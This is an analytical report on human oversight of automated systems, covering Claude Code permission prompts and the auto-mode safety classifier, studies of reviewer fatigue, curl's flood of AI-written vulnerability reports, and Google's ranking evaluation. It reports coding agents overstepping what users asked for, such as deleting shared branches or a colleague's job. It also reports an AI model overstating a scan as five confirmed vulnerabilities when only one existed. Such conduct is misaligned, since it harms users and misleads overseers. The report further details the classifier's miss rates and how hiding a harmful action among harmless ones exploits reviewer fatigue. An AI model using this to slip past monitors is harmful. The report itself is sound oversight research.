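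An outage in February 2026 partly tested Cloudflare's changes while the company was still making them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a failure in the service that announces customers' own internet addresses to the rest of the internet. As part of the resilience plan, engineers had replaced a risky manual step with an automatic task meant to delete only the address blocks that customers wanted removed. Because of a bug, the task began deleting all customers' address blocks in the service.

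The task worked through the list gradually, withdrawing about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in the 50 minutes before an engineer found it and shut it down. Withdrawing them all at that pace would have taken more than three hours, which gave a person time to step in. Nothing stopped the task automatically, because the new rollout system did not yet cover this service. Repairs took hours, and Cloudflare gives the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, although the start and end times it lists are five hours and seven minutes apart.

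Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. Most configuration changes now go out in stages, and the system reverses them automatically if its measurements look bad. If a machine cannot read a new file, it keeps the old one where possible. Cloudflare also created emergency access routes for 18 important services and had more than 200 staff practise using them in April.

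Cloudflare also uses AI to check new code against written engineering rules, and a person must review anything it flags. The company says these rules would have stopped both the November and December faults before release, but that is easier to claim because it wrote the rules after it knew what had gone wrong.

Cloudflare also says that November's fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate. A major Cloudflare incident on 23 October 2026 did not test it; *Cloudflare outage on Oct 23, 2026* (APIStatus.watch, 2026) traces the incident to a connectivity provider. If the new system stops a bad file early, few customers will notice, and outsiders will probably learn of it only if Cloudflare publishes its near misses.

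## People who must approve what AI agents propose

Staged rollout lets engineers judge a change by what it does to the first few machines, but developers who work with a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, often have to approve or reject the commands it proposes before they run. Open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into freely shared software, have a similar task when strangers send them code or bug reports, and many of those strangers now use AI.

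### What a permission prompt shows

In its manual mode, Claude Code reads and searches files freely but asks before it changes a file or runs a command. The user is in the loop because the agent shows the command and waits until the user approves it, rejects it or tells the agent to stop asking about such commands.

The text of a command may not contain what the user needs to know. In one example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. The user would have had to look up who owned the job to catch that mistake at an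 approval prompt.

Anthropic says these prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

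### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic has published two figures for how often users approve permission prompts: 93% in its engineering post on auto mode, the system that now replaces most of these prompts, and 97% in a later announcement in August 2026. The company does not explain the difference. Users may have become less careful, the tool may have asked about more harmless actions, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

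Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well, but the approval rate is poor evidence of it because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 proposes something dangerous and that users reject nothing else. A perfect reviewer would then approve 99.9% of prompts, and one who missed six in seven dangerous commands would approve 99.99%. Real users reject about 3%, probably for many reasons besides danger, so nobody could tell the good reviewer from the bad one by the overall rate.

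Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands, so they evidently do not approve everything. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a command, and users can reject one because they prefer a neater approach, so the difference does not measure how much less attention they pay to commands.

Measuring attention directly requires showing people a dangerous request and counting how many refuse it. Anthropic did this through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier it uses in auto mode.

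| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Combining them would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, where a second check would have been most useful, catching only 6 of 116.

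Approval fatigue partly explains why Anthropic's testers let dangerous commands through. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on, they let through about five out of six, so shorter sessions would not have solved the problem. The unaided analysts in Bono's phishing experiment found 79% of malicious emails. The comparison is rough because the materials were different, but those analysts had been told to look for attacks, whereas the testers were trying to finish a coding task.

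The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own files, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. The true rate for working developers could be considerably higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for a prompt to be a dependable safeguard.

### From approving to interrupting

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users' supervision changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work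 by the agent and typically lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have, in effect, moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). The Decoder interprets the same data to mean that these users do not intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without interruption.

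The reasons people interrupt matter more for safety than how often they do it. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic does not list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons, although some corrections may have had that effect. The interruptions therefore show that people were paying attention to the work, but not that they would have noticed a harmful command.

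Anthropic had Claude sort the interruptions by reason, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying sessions. The trend with experience may also partly reflect which users stayed. People who reach 750 sessions probably differed from occasional users from the start, so the data do not prove that any individual changed with experience.

In a separate sample of about a million actions by customers' agents, Claude judged that 73% had some human involvement and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Human involvement was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for simple ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise complex tasks less closely, even though mistakes in them are likely to be harder to spot.

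### A classifier in place of the user

Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In October the company announced it would extend the mode to most of its other Claude apps.

Auto mode allows actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project without further checks. It sends all riskier actions to a classifier, a language model that decides whether they may proceed. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring toward blocking. If it flags the action, it decides again after reasoning through the case. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot affect its decision.

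When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic has published error rates from several tests. The first three rows come from the engineering post. The others come from the August announcement, and the company had changed the classifier by then.

| Test material | Size | Error rate |
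|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what a user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not stated | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

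The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure and the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

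Anthropic accepted some of these misses to reduce interruptions. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A wrongful block normally leads to one retry, whereas a miss can destroy data, so a company with valuable systems might prefer a stricter setting than a hobbyist would.

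Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study with testers because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

Tests with hidden instructions provide little evidence about the classifier itself. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attempts for auto mode to prevent.

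Anthropic does not claim that the classifier can replace a careful person. It warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it knows too little about the surrounding systems. In the August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. It also concedes in the engineering post that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who really does check every action.

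### How many questions one reviewer can handle

If the classifier leaves some decisions to people, someone must choose how many. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes two hypothetical guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. One sends its reviewer five requests a day and the other sends 500. The second may not be as safe as it seems, because by the 300th routine approval its reviewer is tired and primed to keep clicking, and may approve the one action that matters.

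Turan's result comes from a simulation, not from a study of people. It assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of reviews, *C*, and then becomes less reliable by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. After *n* reviews, reliability is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* set at 25, the reviewer reaches the floor at the 65th request. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand and a guard that scored each one for risk. The best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Both miss rates are high because Turan chose difficult cases on which the guard performed poorly.

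Under this formula, if one dangerous action appears at a random point among 500 requests, the reviewer has about a 27% chance of catching it. A reviewer who gets only five requests is certain to catch it if it is among them. The guard that asks less is therefore safer only if it picks out the dangerous action more than about 27% of the time. If a guard could not tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, asking about everything would still be best in this model, because even a tired reviewer would catch some dangerous actions that would otherwise go unreviewed.

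Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, which supports the direction of Turan's curve. But the curve starts with a perfect reviewer, and the fresh testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that reviewers catch 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The guard that asks five times would need to pick out the dangerous action about 36% of the time to be the safer one. Even if it always did, reviewers would approve 83% of dangerous actions. Asking less often helps, but reviewers also have to judge each request better.

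Attackers can also exploit fatigue by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a guard that sent 26%, the reviewer stayed reliable until there were about 100 harmless actions. Selective review delays this failure but does not rule it out.

It is also not always clear what the guard should ask about. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The reviewers agreed only moderately. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. These reviewers were simulated too, but real teams probably also differ in how much risk they will accept.

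### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Overseers recover from fatigue after a rest, but Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that they also suffer a lasting loss, summed up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". As an automated system takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. The operator must still step in when the system fails, which tends to happen in the rare, difficult cases that demand the most skill.

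Auto mode fits this pattern closely. A developer may let the agent work for hours without approving anything, until the classifier blocks it three times in a row and the tool prompts the developer for a decision. The developer then has to judge an action that the classifier flagged as dangerous, in code that the agent wrote, without having followed the steps that led to it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a feedback loop that is not in Bainbridge's version. AI developers commonly train models on human feedback, and may count an approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thought. Later users would then have even less reason to look closely. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not show that it has happened in any product.

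The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. The most relevant study the paper cites found that experienced developers supervising coding agents used shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A separate experiment found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity does not measure whether someone can spot a harmful command. Much of the other evidence comes from developers' own accounts of losing concentration or from experiments on automation bias in other settings.

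We lack a study that follows the same overseers for months and tests whether they catch fewer planted errors than before. Anthropic's study followed testers within a single session, so it measured fatigue, not loss of skill. The slogan also blurs two causes. In Bainbridge's account, people lose skill because they stop doing the work, so someone who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes their own in the afternoon might lose little. The paper's own remedies, which include regular practice without AI, suggest the same.

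One objection the paper answers is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people cannot learn it. The paper also rejects the objection that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated models that reliable and existing rules already require oversight. It pays less attention to the possibility that automatic checks will do most of the overseeing, which is the direction Anthropic has taken.

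Several of the paper's remedies would change how reviewers make decisions. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or review a finished unit of work instead of approving 50 commands one by one. Reviewers reject plans at a high rate, which gives some reason to expect that they would engage more with larger units. Organisations could also have an agent's work approved by people who don't benefit from the approval. A developer at a permission prompt does benefit, because refusing delays the developer's own task. The paper acknowledges that users may dislike systems that slow them down, and that tracking how long reviewers take amounts to workplace surveillance.

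### How AI-written reports strained curl

Maintainers normally avoid that conflict of interest because they judge what other people send them. Their problem is the volume of submissions, which the curl project has documented unusually well. curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates that it has thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices.

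During 2025, the curl project received growing numbers of worthless security reports produced with AI. It paid rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, so a report that took seconds to generate might earn money, while the maintainers had to investigate each one. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg added a form on which people had to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards.

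The maintainers still had a heavy workload after the worthless reports disappeared. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report in April still showed signs of AI use, but most were now detailed and competent. The maintainers confirmed 15 to 16% as vulnerabilities, at least as many as before the wave of AI reports, and many others identified ordinary bugs. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that more than one report a day was arriving in late May, double the rate in 2025 and four to five times the rate in 2024.

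On one Thursday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. It was a public holiday, and Stenberg was mostly away from his keyboard. He wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026 that two years earlier this would have been two months' worth.

Better reports can mean more work for the people who receive them. A maintainer can close a worthless report once its claim fails, but a genuine one requires a patch, a search for the version that introduced the flaw, a public advisory and correspondence with the person who found it. At April's confirmation rate, the team had to assess six or seven reports for each confirmed vulnerability, so one report a day led to roughly one confirmed vulnerability a week. By 5 June 2026, 13 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, more than curl had ever announced at once, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of that date.

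The maintainers also could not rely on an AI's own assessment of its findings. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg on a scan of curl's code in which a new Anthropic model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that the scan had found only one low-severity problem.

Stenberg typically works 50 hours a week on curl. In late May he wrote that he was working more than before and spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and he worried about his teammates. He wanted companies that use curl to pay for more developers but did not expect them to. The extra work improved curl, because each confirmed report led to a fix. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

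The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, a pause Stenberg (2026) describes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts on his blog. He ignored the one report that reached his private address. The rules for organisations that register vulnerabilities, as curl does, require an answer within 72 hours in some critical cases, but no such case arose. Customers with support contracts kept their service, and no company bought a new contract because of the pause. The maintainers felt relieved within days, and they caught up on features and documentation.

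The pause may have done harm that nobody has yet seen. A flaw that someone could have reported on 1 July stayed open for at least another month, and Stenberg had warned in April that attackers could find flaws with the same tools. When the pause ended, he did not know whether anyone had used it to attack curl's users, though he said that would surprise him. A later report of a serious flaw led the team to bring its next release forward to 14 October. That release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first that curl had rated "high" since 2023. Stenberg does not say whether anyone could have reported that flaw in July.

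### The maintainer who refused

In the AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, an AI agent offered malicious code to a maintainer, who refused it. This shows that a human approval step can stop an agent's harmful proposal, although one refusal does not show how often maintainers catch such code. A maintainer is better placed to stop these proposals than a user clicking through prompts.

Maintainers know the software they protect, so they can ask whether a change belongs in the project and compare it with code they have read or written. But a user at a permission prompt may have asked for help because the task is unfamiliar. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi mention experienced developers who rely too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language new to them.

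The maintainer also has more time. A proposed change can usually wait for days while somebody tests it or asks the sender what it is for. Claude Code also does nothing until the user answers its prompt, but the delay holds up the user's own work. The next prompt may arrive within a minute, and the user has little reason to spend ten minutes checking a command that is almost certainly harmless.

Refusing is easier for the maintainer, too. If he turns down a change, the software stays as it was and the sender has to make a better case. He can refuse because the change's purpose is unclear or its quality is poor, without proving bad intent. By contrast, OpenAI's test run in June was already under way, and somebody on call would have had to justify stopping it. A user who rejects a command must find another way to finish the task, so approving is more convenient even when the user has doubts.

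These advantages depend on a manageable workload. A maintainer who receives 18 security reports in a day has less time for each one and for reviewing code. In the months before the July pause, curl's team had left requests for new features and changes waiting. Stenberg says his team can ignore reports if it has to, but feels obliged to deal with them because the software runs on devices everywhere.

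## How people oversee Google's search ranking

The curl maintainers could leave a proposed change waiting, but a search engine has to answer at once. Google ranks pages in less than half a second and handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day, according to Search Engine Land. If a reviewer needed ten seconds to approve each page of results, Google would need about 5.4 million reviewers working seven hours every day.

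Having people approve each web page instead of each search would be no easier. Google says its index, the database its results come from, covers hundreds of billions of pages. The company uses about 16,000 quality raters, who are paid to score sample search results against written guidelines. If the index held only 100 billion pages and each rater checked one a minute for seven hours a day, the raters would need about 41 years to check every page once.

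Google's staff therefore approve changes to the ranking system, not individual rankings, and they test the changes on samples of searches. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about the contracts Google used to shut out rival search engines. Google employees testified under oath, and many internal documents became public.

### How a search becomes a list of results

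Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search at Google, testified to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that the web has trillions of pages and a "quite shocking" amount of spam, so Google first chooses which pages to index. It cannot show the others. For each word, the index lists the pages that contain it, like the index at the back of a book.

When someone searches, software compares the lists for the words in the query and looks for pages that appear on all of them. There may be ten million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) explains how Google narrows them down:

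1. Each list starts with the pages most likely to be good, so the software stops once it has collected tens of thousands.
2. Ranking signals give these pages a score, based for example on how well they match the topic, which pages link to them and where the user is. The software keeps the best few hundred.
3. Deep-learning models, which find complex patterns in large amounts of data, adjust the scores of the remaining pages.
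4. The software sorts the pages by score, and another system decides where to add features such as maps and images.

A page that drops out at the second step usually cannot return at the third, however good it is. RankEmbed, one of the deep-learning models, also helps find pages at the start, including some that the word lists would miss.

Rankings can also change when nobody has changed the software. A signal called Navboost records which results people clicked for each query over the past 13 months, so new clicks can alter the order. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), expert testimony for the plaintiffs, quotes Google documents on a faster system, Instant Glue, which uses the last 24 hours of clicks and other interactions with a delay of about ten minutes. One document gives the example of a search for "nice pictures" on the day of an attack in Nice, France, when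 Instant Glue would remove the usual block of images because most people now wanted news. Engineers can test such a system beforehand, but they cannot approve each change it makes to the results.

It is also hard for a person to work out why one page ranks above another. In interview notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, a Google engineer said that Google sets most signals by regression, a statistical method for finding the numbers that best fit a set of examples. In its later ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) compared a major signal to a pyramid. Simple counts, such as the number of clicks, feed into other signals, which feed into the few at the top that determine a page's final score.

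### One change from idea to launch

In 2017, Google shortened the click history that Navboost uses from 18 months to 13. Nayak confirmed the main steps of that change in court. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview of the rating programme, describes the usual procedure.

A change starts with an idea for improving the results. In a deposition that Oard quotes, Nayak said his team often looks at low-scoring searches to find out what the system is missing. Engineers then build a trial version of the change and choose a sample of searches, typically a few hundred, to test it on.

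Raters judge each result in two ways. For "Page Quality", they ask how well the page achieves its purpose, whether it could harm people, and whether its author and website deserve trust. For "Needs Met", they ask how well the page serves someone who typed that query. Even an excellent page about the Turkish city of Batman fails to meet the needs of a person in California who searches for "batman" and almost certainly wants the superhero.

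Google combines raters' judgements into a score called IS. The version its expert used at the trial covered the first five positions on the page. According to Oard's slides, the weights were 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, which is one divided by the position. If *g*<sub>1</sub> is the grade of the first result, *g*<sub>2</sub> that of the second and so on, the weighted total before any rescaling is

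*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>/2 + *g*<sub>3</sub>/3 + *g*<sub>4</sub>/4 + *g*<sub>5</sub>/5

The first result carries about 44% of the weight. The sixth carries none.

In a side-by-side experiment, raters see the results with and without a ranking change and say which they prefer and why. They can notice problems that don't show up when each result is graded separately, such as five good results that all contain the same information. For the Navboost change, Google first ran an evaluation on random traffic and then a side-by-side experiment.

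The next step was a live experiment. Google usually starts such experiments with 0.1% of users or fewer and compares them with a control group. It looks at what they click, how long they take to click, how many searches they make and how many they abandon. A group of 0.1% would make about 13.7 million searches a day if its members searched as often as everyone else. For Navboost, Google instead mixed the results of the old and new versions into a single list and inferred from the clicks which version was better.

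Data scientists, product managers and engineers then review the evidence and decide whether to launch. Changes also go through privacy and legal checks. Nayak took part in the decision on Navboost, although he had not worked on the change. He testified that he would not have approved it without adequate experiments.

These reviewers are in the loop because a change does not launch until they approve it. They have better information than a developer judging an AI agent's command from its text, since they can see how the change affected real searches. But they see mostly averages, and after they approve a system that learns from clicks, it keeps changing rankings without further review.

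Google runs many tests for each search change it launches. In 2016, it ran 130,336 search quality tests, 18,015 side-by-side experiments and 9,800 live experiments, and launched 1,653 changes, according to Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*. In 2019, it ran more than 17,000 live experiments and launched about 3,600 changes. It made more than 4,725 changes in 2022, or about 13 a day. For 2023, the search-optimisation site Seonio gives a total of 719,326 tests.

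Google's figures for 2019 work out to nearly five live experiments per launch. Google presents the gap between the two as a sign that only the best improvements get through. But engineers may run several experiments on one change, as they did with Navboost, so the ratio doesn't measure the share of proposals that reviewers reject.

### What the raters influence

The roughly 16,000 raters work for outside companies and speak more than 80 languages between them. About 7,000 are in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in the Asia-Pacific region and 1,000 in Latin America. They must pass a test on the guidelines, which were 182 pages long in the September 2025 edition, according to Seonio. Google tells them to represent the people of their region and to leave out their own opinions.

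When Google updated its rater guidelines in November 2023, it repeated that raters' scores "don't directly influence ranking" (Google, 2023). Google says the same on a help page and explains that it uses the scores to evaluate changes. A reader could easily conclude that raters only test the ranking system and don't help build it.

The court record shows that they do both. RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, learn from two main sources, according to the 2025 ruling: records of past searches and scores from human raters. Oard's slides include a table, adapted from one that Google's own expert presented, of how Google trains six parts of its ranking system:

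| Part of the system | How Google uses raters' scores |
|---|---|
| Navboost | To set parameters that give the highest-rated results |
| RankBrain and DeepRank | To fine-tune the models after earlier training |
| QBST and Term Weighting | To train how the signal feeds into the ranking |
| RankEmbedBERT | As training data, along with documents, queries and clicks |

In the interview notes, the Google engineer also lists raters' labels among the data from which Google calculates most signals.

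Google's statement is accurate if "directly" means that a rater cannot move a particular page. A medical site does not drop in the results because one rater gives it the lowest grade. But if thousands of raters give low grades to medical pages with no named author, a model trained on those grades may learn to rank such pages lower, including millions that no rater has seen. Google's own overview acknowledges this indirect effect, though less prominently, when it says that ratings improve the systems by giving them "positive and negative examples of search results".

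Raters are therefore neither in the loop nor on it. They cannot block a launch, stop a system or reverse a ranking. Any influence they have comes from many scores combined, so one careless or biased rater can do little damage. But the site owner in the example could not appeal against a rating, because no single rating caused the site's position.

Using the same kind of score for training and testing also weakens the test. Oard calls this "teaching to the test". If raters tend to overrate pages that look professional, a model trained on their scores will favour such pages, and other raters with the same tendency will score its results higher even if searchers are no better off. Oard, who was arguing for Google's opponents, said this inflated Google's measured lead over Microsoft's Bing, which does not train on Google's scores. The problem exists regardless of how Google compares with Bing.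 Live experiments offer some protection because they measure what users do, although clicks have biases of their own.

### What the tests miss

Rare faults are the hardest to find. Suppose a change ruins one search in 10,000. A sample of 300 searches has only about a 3% chance of including one of them, by the sampling formula used earlier for security alerts. After a full launch, the fault would ruin about 1.4 million searches a day. A live experiment on 0.1% of users would include about 1,400 ruined searches a day out of 13.7 million, so the average number of abandoned searches would hardly change.

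Google (2008) wrote that it received many millions of queries every day that it had never seen before and would never see again, and that it could not measure "anything close to" all future queries. User data helps less with rare queries because they have few clicks to learn from. Google can reduce the problem by drawing a separate sample of rare queries, but somebody first has to suspect that a change affects them.

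Raters can also misjudge a search that is in the sample. According to Google's internal documents, quoted by Oard, raters may not understand technical queries, cannot accurately judge how popular something is, and tend to undervalue recent results. For example, a rater who does not know that a new version of a programming language came out last week may give full marks to instructions that no longer work. Google's expert testified that the company runs all rater experiments on the mobile version of the results, so raters could miss a fault that appears only on desktop.

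Google's staff know that the score is incomplete. One internal document from 2021 calls it "an approximation of user utility" and urges staff to look for real value to users, supported by other measures. Those measures, such as clicks and abandoned searches, mainly track behavior on the results page. They are weak evidence of whether an answer was true, since someone who believes a false answer may click once and leave satisfied, without searching again.

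### Sites that lose their visitors

The tests measure how well Google serves searchers, so they may miss serious harm to website owners. If a change replaces the top result with a page that raters grade equally, the score stays the same and searchers lose nothing, but the owner of the replaced page may lose most of the site's visitors.

Nayak's testimony suggests how little a small site affects the IS score. To show that half a point is a large difference, he said that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower Google's score by about that much. Removing a site that contributed one ten-thousandth as much as Wikipedia would lower it by about 0.00005 points. The margin of error in the trial's comparison of Google with Bing was about 0.33 points, more than 6,000 times as large.

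A live experiment does not reveal this harm either. When only 0.1% of users see the new ranking, even a site that it hides completely still gets visits from everyone else, so it loses about 0.1% of its usual visits from Google, a drop too small for its owner to notice. The damage becomes noticeable only after the full launch. Staged rollout works better for a faulty security update, because the first computers to receive it crash and the others do not.

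In 2022, Google introduced a "helpful content" system to favour pages written for people over pages written mainly to attract search traffic. In March 2024, it made this part of its core ranking systems. Google says its systems mostly assess individual pages but also use signals about whole sites. If such a signal wrongly marks a site as unhelpful, the error can affect many of its pages. Google adds that a poor site-wide signal does not make every page rank poorly. This limits the damage but also makes the error harder for the site's owner to recognise.

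Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, cites a study in which visits to media sites more than halved in the two years to early 2026. A few outlets lost more than 90% of their visitors. Webb links this to the AI-generated answers that Google now places above many results. However, Google also changed its ranking thousands of times in those years, and people found other ways to get news, so the figures do not show how much of the fall came from any one cause.

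Losses like these can have slow effects that no short experiment would detect. A page that drops in the results receives fewer clicks, which may make Navboost less likely to move it back up. A site that loses its income may publish less or close, and searchers then lose a source they might have wanted. In a test that lasts weeks and affects one user in a thousand, the site keeps its income and keeps publishing.

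A site's owner might reasonably ask Google to correct such a mistake by hand. Human reviewers do penalise or remove single sites, but Google says in its overview that people could not rate every page on the web and that using individual ratings to rank pages would not be feasible. Google usually responds to a bad result by using it to improve the system. This may fix the same mistake for thousands of other sites, but the site that complained may have to wait for a change that happens to help it.

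If Google raised a single site by hand, another would have to move down, and its owner would have no say in the decision. Google would also favour sites whose owners know how to attract attention, and it would have to defend each choice against accusations of bias. These are good reasons not to adjust rankings on request, but weaker reasons not to investigate. Google could examine sudden losses at a random sample of established sites, count how many it considers mistakes, and give that number to the people who approve the next change.

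### AI-generated answers above the results

For some searches, Google places an AI Overview, an answer written by its Gemini models, above the list of results. With an ordinary list, users choose which page to trust. An overview combines information from several pages into one text, so any mistake appears in Google's own answer.

The most detailed measurement published in 2026 of how accurate Google's AI Overviews are comes from Oumi, an AI company that tested them for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with checkable answers. In October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, 85% of the answers were correct, compared with 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

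AI models judged the answers, and Oumi used a hand-verified accuracy rate for these judges to estimate the true results. In a correction of this kind, let *o* be the share of answers that the judge marks as wrong, *f* the share of correct answers that it wrongly fails and *m* the share of wrong answers that it misses. The true error rate is then

(*o* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

For example, suppose a judge marks 10% of all answers as wrong, but it marks 2% of the correct answers as wrong and misses 10% of the wrong ones. The true error rate would be about 9.1%.

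SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so chance would shift a 9% error rate by less than one percentage point either way. The improvement from 85% to 91% is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test may not represent ordinary searches well, because people also use Google to find shops, compare products or reach a particular website, which SimpleQA does not cover.

Google says the study has "serious holes", according to The Decoder. Particle.news' *Study Says Google’s AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* reports that Google pointed to problems in the benchmark, which OpenAI built, and said that its ranking and safety systems screen out poor sources. If 3% of the benchmark's reference answers were wrong, overviews that answered those questions correctly would be counted as mistaken, and the real error rate might be closer to 6% than 9%. Such errors would not explain the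 improvement between the two rounds, because both used the same benchmark. Oumi also has an interest in the subject, since it makes a model that detects unsupported claims in AI-generated text.

News reports disagree about how many wrong answers this means. Search Engine Land writes of tens of millions an hour, while Digital Today gives tens of millions a day. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, calculates 225 billion a year, or about 600 million a day, which implies that half of all searches show an overview. The number of errors a day is

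searches a day × share with an overview × error rate

The table uses 13.7 billion searches a day. It includes a lower error rate of 3%, in case ordinary searches are much easier than the test questions.

| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers a day at a 9% error rate | Wrong answers a day at a 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 123 million | 41 million |
| 25% | 308 million | 103 million |
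| 50% | 616 million | 205 million |
| 100% | 1.2 billion | 411 million |

Even the lowest figure is 41 million a day. Reviewers could not check all the overviews before users see them, but a sample is enough to notice a problem this common. If the error rate is 9%, they should find about 27 wrong answers in a sample of 300 factual questions, provided that they check the facts and not just whether the answer seems helpful. Sampling would not work as well for a fault that affects one search in 10,000.

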